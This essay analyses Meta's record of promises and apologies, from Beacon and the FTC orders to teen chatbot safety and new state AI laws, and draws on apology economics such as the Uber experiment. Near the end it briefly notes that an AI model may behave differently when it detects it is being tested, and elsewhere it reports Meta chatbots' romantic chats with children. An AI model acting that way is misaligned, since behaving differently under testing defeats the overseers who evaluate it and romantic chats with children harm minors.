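New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. The New York law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Unlike audits under the White House accord, these will not depend on Meta's willingness to continue them.

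The fines are small for Meta. California can fine it up to $1 million per violation and New York up to $1 million for a first violation, and Meta took in that much every three minutes in 2025. An investigation could hurt the company more than the fine, by forcing it to hand over internal documents like those New Mexico obtained about its chatbots. A false public statement about safety could also lead to a deception case under consumer-protection law, where penalties can be far larger.

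These laws mostly enforce promises that Meta writes for itself. By contrast, the FTC's orders and the 2026 settlement with the states contain terms that Meta had to negotiate and can't change alone. California can punish Meta for ignoring Meta's framework, but a vague clause in that framework gives the state little to enforce. If Meta continued to develop a model that its staff had rated critical, the state would have to show that the risks were not "within acceptable levels" before it could punish Meta.

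## What the cases share and where they differ

The table compares the main promises from the social media and chatbot cases. Its last column names whoever was pressing Meta when it acted, though Meta may have had other reasons to act. The verdicts on the two FTC orders rest on allegations that no court has tested.

| Promise | Delivered? | Worked? | Lasted? | Could an outsider check? | Who forced the change? |
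|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Feed controls (2006) | Yes | Partly | Unknown | Partly | Users |
| Beacon consent and off switch (2007) | Yes | Probably | Until Beacon closed | Yes | Users, campaigners and partner companies |
| No storage of refused Beacon data (2007) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No | A security researcher |
| User votes (2009) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Users |
| Simpler privacy controls (2010) | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Users and campaigners |
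| First FTC order (2012) | Partly | No | Replaced in 2020 | Only the FTC | Campaigners and the FTC |
| End of apps' access to friends' data (2014) | Late | Not in time | Disputed | Partly | Unclear |
| Audit of apps (2018) | Partly | Unknown | Unknown | No | Journalists |
| Less data for developers (2018) | Yes | Probably | At least until late 2019 | Partly | Journalists |
| Clear History (2018) | Late | For few users | At least until 2021 | Partly | Journalists |
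| Second FTC order (2020) | Partly | Unknown | Yes | Only the FTC | The FTC |
| Hiding harmful posts from teenagers (January 2024) | Partly | Poorly in 2025 | Tightened in 2025 | Partly | Whistleblowers, senators and states |
| Teen Accounts (September 2024) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Whistleblowers, senators and states |
| Age check for adult birthdays (September 2024) | Yes | No | No | Only because Meta disclosed it | Whistleblowers, senators and states |
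| New training for chatbots (2025) | By Meta's account | Unknown | Unknown | Partly | Journalists |
| Parents' switch for AI characters (2025) | Apparently not | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not yet | Journalists |
| Summaries of teenagers' AI chats (2025) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Journalists |
| Suspension of AI characters for teenagers (2026) | Apparently | Unknown | Apparently | Yes | Unclear |
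| Settlement with the states (2026) | Too early | Too early | Ten-year term | An auditor, and partly the public | The states |

Meta released some version of all 19 promised reforms except, apparently, the parents' switch for AI characters, where it took the stricter step of suspending teenagers' access. No reform is marked with a plain "yes" in the column for whether it worked, partly because only Meta has the data that would settle the question.

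Meta did best when it could keep a promise by adding a setting or changing what data it gave other companies. It built the News Feed controls in three days and cut developers' access to data within weeks. It did worse when the work was harder. Clear History required engineers to rebuild some of Facebook's systems, the app audit meant reconstructing what developers had done years earlier, and the filters for teenagers had to recognize harmful posts however people worded them.

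A promise's effect on Meta's business may matter as much as its difficulty. Hardly any of the promises that Meta volunteered reduced the data it collected or the time people spent on its apps. The two-hour daily limit for teenagers clearly reduces time spent, but Meta agreed to it in the middle of a trial. Teen Accounts and the suspension of AI characters are partial exceptions, since both probably led teenagers to use Meta's products somewhat less.

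### Whether checks and penalties helped

Outside checks worked best when someone could identify a specific fault. After Berteau recorded his computer sending data to Facebook, the company admitted that it received data on logged-out Beacon users. Meta deleted its rules on romantic chats with children after Reuters asked about them.

The evidence on penalties is weaker. If the FTC's allegations are right, the threat of fines under the 2012 order did not stop Facebook from repeating the conduct that led to the order. The effect of the $5 billion penalty is unknown. Comparing these cases directly with voluntary promises would also be unfair, because regulators tend to step in after the worst failures. Binding orders do at least last, because Meta can't drop their terms on its own the way it dropped its age check.

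Newsday (2026) reported that Meta's shares closed up about 1% on the day of the settlement with the states, much as Facebook's had risen in 2019 on news of the FTC fine. The penalties may still have influenced managers, who also want to avoid trials and the disclosures that come with them.

The settlement's terms are much easier to test than most of Zuckerberg's promises. Meta must respond within six hours to 90% of teenagers' reports of potentially harmful content, according to the California Attorney General's Office. A court order also bars it from making misleading statements about its safety features. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement with Meta to Protect Kids* adds that the auditor and the states will check that the changes are in place and working. By contrast, the "industry-leading efforts" that Zuckerberg promised families in 2024 came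 with no clear standard for what would count as a breach.

### When an apology means something

Economists call a message "cheap talk" when the sender gives up nothing by sending it. A company can apologize whether or not it intends to reform, so a listener learns nothing about its intentions from the apology.

Ho (2012), in *Apologies as Signals*, developed a theory of when an apology does carry information. In its simplest form, a customer has had a bad experience and can't tell whether the company is untrustworthy or just unlucky. The company decides whether to apologize, and the customer then decides whether to stay. It pays the company to apologize if:

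profit from a customer who stays × increase in the chance of staying > cost of the apology

Suppose an apology raises the chance that a customer stays by 20 percentage points. A trustworthy company expects to earn $20 from a customer who stays, so apologizing is worth $4 to it. An untrustworthy company expects only $5, because the customer will soon find out and leave, so apologizing is worth $1. If an apology costs ten cents, both companies will apologize, and the customer can't tell from the apology which one to trust. If it costs $2, only the trustworthy company will apologize, and the customer is right to trust it more.

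The theory assumes that disappointed customers leave, and in that respect it fits Facebook badly. Facebook's users had friends and relatives on the site, and few seem to have quit over News Feed. An untrustworthy social network might therefore gain almost as much from an apology as a trustworthy one would.

The prospect of later consequences can also deter a speaker from making a promise he doesn't mean to keep. Breaking a promise is embarrassing if anyone can check it, and expensive if it carries a legal penalty. Outsiders could check Zuckerberg's 2010 promise of simpler controls within weeks, but it carried no penalty. They couldn't even check Facebook's promise to discard Beacon data. Admitting fault can be risky too, since opponents may quote the admission in court. By that measure, Zuckerberg's "It was my mistake" in 2018 was more credible than the sympathy he expressed for the families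 in 2024.

People also respond differently to different kinds of fault. *Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) describes an earlier experiment in which participants watched an interview with a job candidate accused of filing an incorrect tax return. They trusted her more if she apologized than if she denied it when the accusation was incompetence, but the reverse was true when it was dishonesty. Zuckerberg usually apologized for doing a bad job or moving too fast, which are faults of competence, while the FTC accused Facebook of deception. His apologies may have been sincere, but they were also the kind that people accept most readily.

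### The Uber experiment

The best evidence on whether companies' apologies work comes from the ride-hailing company Uber. Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, first estimated that riders who arrived very late spent 5% to 10% less with Uber afterward than similar riders who arrived on time. They then tested whether an apology could win that money back, in an experiment on 1.5 million riders in six of Uber's largest markets in 2017:

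1. Riders entered the experiment when their trip was among the latest 5% in their city, which usually meant arriving at least 10 to 15 minutes after the time Uber had estimated.
2. The researchers divided them into eight groups. One group received nothing, and one received a $5 coupon with no apology.
3. The other six received an apology by email an hour after the ride. It was either a basic apology, an admission that the estimate was Uber's fault, or a promise to do better, and each version came with or without a $5 coupon.
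4. The researchers tracked what the riders spent over the next 84 days, after subtracting the value of any coupons.

The table shows how much more or less each group spent than the riders who received nothing. The margins of error are roughly 1 to 1.6 percentage points either way.

| What riders received | After 7 days | After 84 days |
|---|---|---|
| Coupon only | +1.5% | +0.8% |
| Basic apology | +0.7% | −0.9% |
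| Basic apology and coupon | +1.5% | +0.9% |
| Admission of fault | +0.6% | −0.6% |
| Admission of fault and coupon | +1.3% | +1.1% |
| Promise to do better | −0.2% | −1.4% |
| Promise to do better and coupon | +0.8% | −0.6% |

Apologies without coupons did little, and their combined effect was slightly negative by the end. Coupons helped a little. In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers wrote that riders who got an explicit promise, even with a coupon, would eventually have spent more if they had received no apology. The evidence for this is weaker than the summary suggests, because the −0.6% estimate is well within the margin of error.

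The researchers also tested repeated apologies by sending another one to half of the riders who had a second or third late trip. A second apology with a coupon made no clear difference. Among riders with three late trips, those who received a third apology and coupon spent less than those who received only two, so the extra apology itself seems to have reduced spending. Halperin and colleagues think that riders treat an apology as a promise and judge the company more harshly when it fails again.

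Three of the four researchers, including Uber's former chief economist, had worked for the company, but their contract did not let it review the manuscript before publication. A study at Via, another ride-hailing company, also found that a coupon after a bad ride raised spending but an apology alone did not. The result may not hold everywhere, since an earlier study of an auction website found that a plain apology worked better than money. Only about 30% of the Uber emails were opened, so many riders never read the apology.

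### From riders to the public

The experiment shows how customers respond to an apology, but not whether the company deserves their trust. Uber's riders spent more after receiving a coupon, even though it did not make their next trip any faster. A chief executive could likewise win people back with an expensive apology without changing anything at the company.

The circumstances were also very different. A late trip is a small harm, often caused by traffic, and a rider can easily use another service next time. Facebook chose Beacon's opt-out design, and a user who objected could not take their friends elsewhere. Uber wrote privately to each rider, while Zuckerberg was speaking to investors, employees and regulators as well as users and, in 2018 and 2024, to members of Congress. Page views or revenue would therefore be a poor measure of whether his apologies worked.

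The finding about repetition probably applies more widely, because it depends only on the audience remembering the last promise. Gabrielle Adams of the University of Virginia made the same point about Facebook in 2018, saying in the Batten School's *Does It Mean Anything That Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg is Apologizing—Again?* that "at some point apologies become empty words" if the company kept infringing on users' privacy.

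### Is the record fair to Meta?

The table covers only cases in which something went wrong, so it can't show how often the company breaks its promises. Comparisons between the promises in the table are probably less affected. Facebook added a setting within days but had not finished auditing thousands of apps after more than a year, and it would take many forgotten successes to hide that difference.

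Frequent apologies could show either carelessness or responsiveness. Tufekci found that by 2008 Zuckerberg had written only four posts on Facebook's blog, and all of them apologized for or explained a decision that had upset users. Whether the same faults recurred helps distinguish the two explanations. Many did not, and no later case in the table involves publishing people's purchases to their friends without their consent. But responsiveness poorly describes the company's record on apps' access to friends' data, which appears in the FTC's 2011 complaint, Facebook's 2014 promise, the Cambridge Analytica scandal and the FTC's 2019 allegations.

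In a September interview with the podcast Acquired (2024), Zuckerberg objected that Facebook had accepted too much blame. He meant this seriously, though his line about no longer apologizing was a joke. He said that after the 2016 election he had treated criticism of Facebook as a corporate problem, to be solved by taking responsibility, when much of it was political. He expected Meta's reputation to take about ten more years to recover.

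*Zuckerberg Vows To Stop Apologizing To Bad Faith Politicians*, published on Mike Masnick's site Techdirt, welcomed the idea of a more candid Zuckerberg but complained that he could have explained the difficult trade-offs years earlier and had given in to political pressure each time.

His argument has some force for the broad apology of 2018, which covered fake news and foreign interference in elections as well as privacy. But he dated the mistake to 2016, so the argument doesn't apply to News Feed, Beacon or the privacy changes of 2009. It also has little bearing on whether Facebook kept its promises. Even if Facebook was blameless in the Cambridge Analytica affair, it promised to deliver Clear History within a few months and took almost 21 months to do so.

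Zuckerberg also conceded that Meta is "not super credible" when it defends itself, and said it should support more independent research before a dispute begins. In 2018, Tufekci had called for giving independent researchers secure access to Facebook's data. Zuckerberg was still admitting mistakes in June 2026, when he said Meta had made some in an AI-driven reorganization expected to affect about 20% of its workforce (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg admits Meta has 'made mistakes'*).

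### The argument over AI

Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) make the most detailed case for applying this record to AI in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, written for the privacy group EPIC. They argue that Meta has kept releasing risky products until the backlash threatened its profits, and that its AI products follow the same pattern. In their best example, which resembles Beacon, Meta's AI app published users' questions about health, relationships, legal cases and other topics on a public feed, and many of the users did not know their questions were public.

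They were responding to Meta's plan to have AI assess the risks of new products, a job that people had traditionally done. They expect an AI trained on Meta's past decisions to approve the kinds of product that Meta approved before. Their broader claim that AI can't identify new risks is out of date, but their main argument doesn't depend on it, because the same executives decide how much risk to accept whether people or AI carry out the assessment.

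Other critics point to Meta's business and its language. Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Is Out of Ideas* argues that Meta's advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic is its huge store of data about people's behavior, which would give it the same reason to collect data as before. Bernoff, in *Why I don't trust Mark Zuckerberg and his "AI future for everyone"*, compares Meta's talk of empowering everyone with its earlier talk of community. This comparison is weaker evidence, because a company can use the same slogans and still behave better.

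The opposing case is less developed, and the closest published version is a July 2025 post by Zuckerberg, quoted by Fortune (2025). He wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "rigorous about mitigating these risks". If the risks are new, Meta's record on privacy settings may be a poor guide to how it will handle them. Different people also do much of the work, under written procedures that did not exist in 2006 or 2018. Meta's disclosure of unfavorable test results in its Muse Spark reports supports this view.

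That is a good reason not to treat an old failure as proof of a new one. But Zuckerberg himself said Meta would be rigorous, which is no harder to say than his earlier promises to do better. The new procedures are stronger evidence because outsiders can at least compare them with what Meta does.

### What carries over

Zuckerberg has the same control over Meta's AI pledges as he had over its earlier promises. He told the Acquired podcast that his board tried to fire him in 2006, when he refused to sell Facebook to Yahoo for $1 billion, and that he then sought a structure that would make him harder to remove. He also said that without control he might not have persuaded investors to fund Meta's work on virtual and augmented reality. That control would let him pay for expensive safety measures, but it also lets him overrule his staff, as he reportedly did over the rules for chatbots and the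 launch of the Muse agent.

So does Meta's preference for releasing products early. In the same interview, Zuckerberg said the company often debates whether to spend a few more months improving a product, and that he wants a culture that values releasing it and learning from the response. He gave AI as an example, because nobody yet knew which uses would prove most valuable. This approach suits a feature like News Feed, where users noticed the fault within hours and Facebook could fix it within days, but it is much less suited to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because the first sign of a fault might be an attack.

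Advertising incentives probably affect some AI products more than others. Personal agents and advertising businesses both work better when they know more about the user. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* promises an agent that understands "everything you care about", with "strong privacy and security options". Since 2006, Meta has usually responded to privacy complaints by offering options, whose value depends on the default settings. Refusing to explain how to make a pathogen, by contrast, costs Meta almost no advertising revenue.

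Public pressure may not carry over to Meta's AI safety pledges. Users could see News Feed, parents could describe what had happened to their children, and reporters could talk to a chatbot. But few people outside Meta can tell whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested, so an outcry may come too late or not at all.

The part of the record most relevant to these risks is how Meta responded to warnings before the public knew of a problem. Travelocity's marketing chief warned Facebook about Beacon, Clegg asked for more staff to protect users' well-being, and child safety employees objected to romantic chatbots, but none of them seems to have got what they wanted before the problem became public. Warnings that managers heeded are much less likely to have become public, so these cases can't show how often Meta heeds warnings. They do show that having employees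 who recognize a danger has not always been enough.
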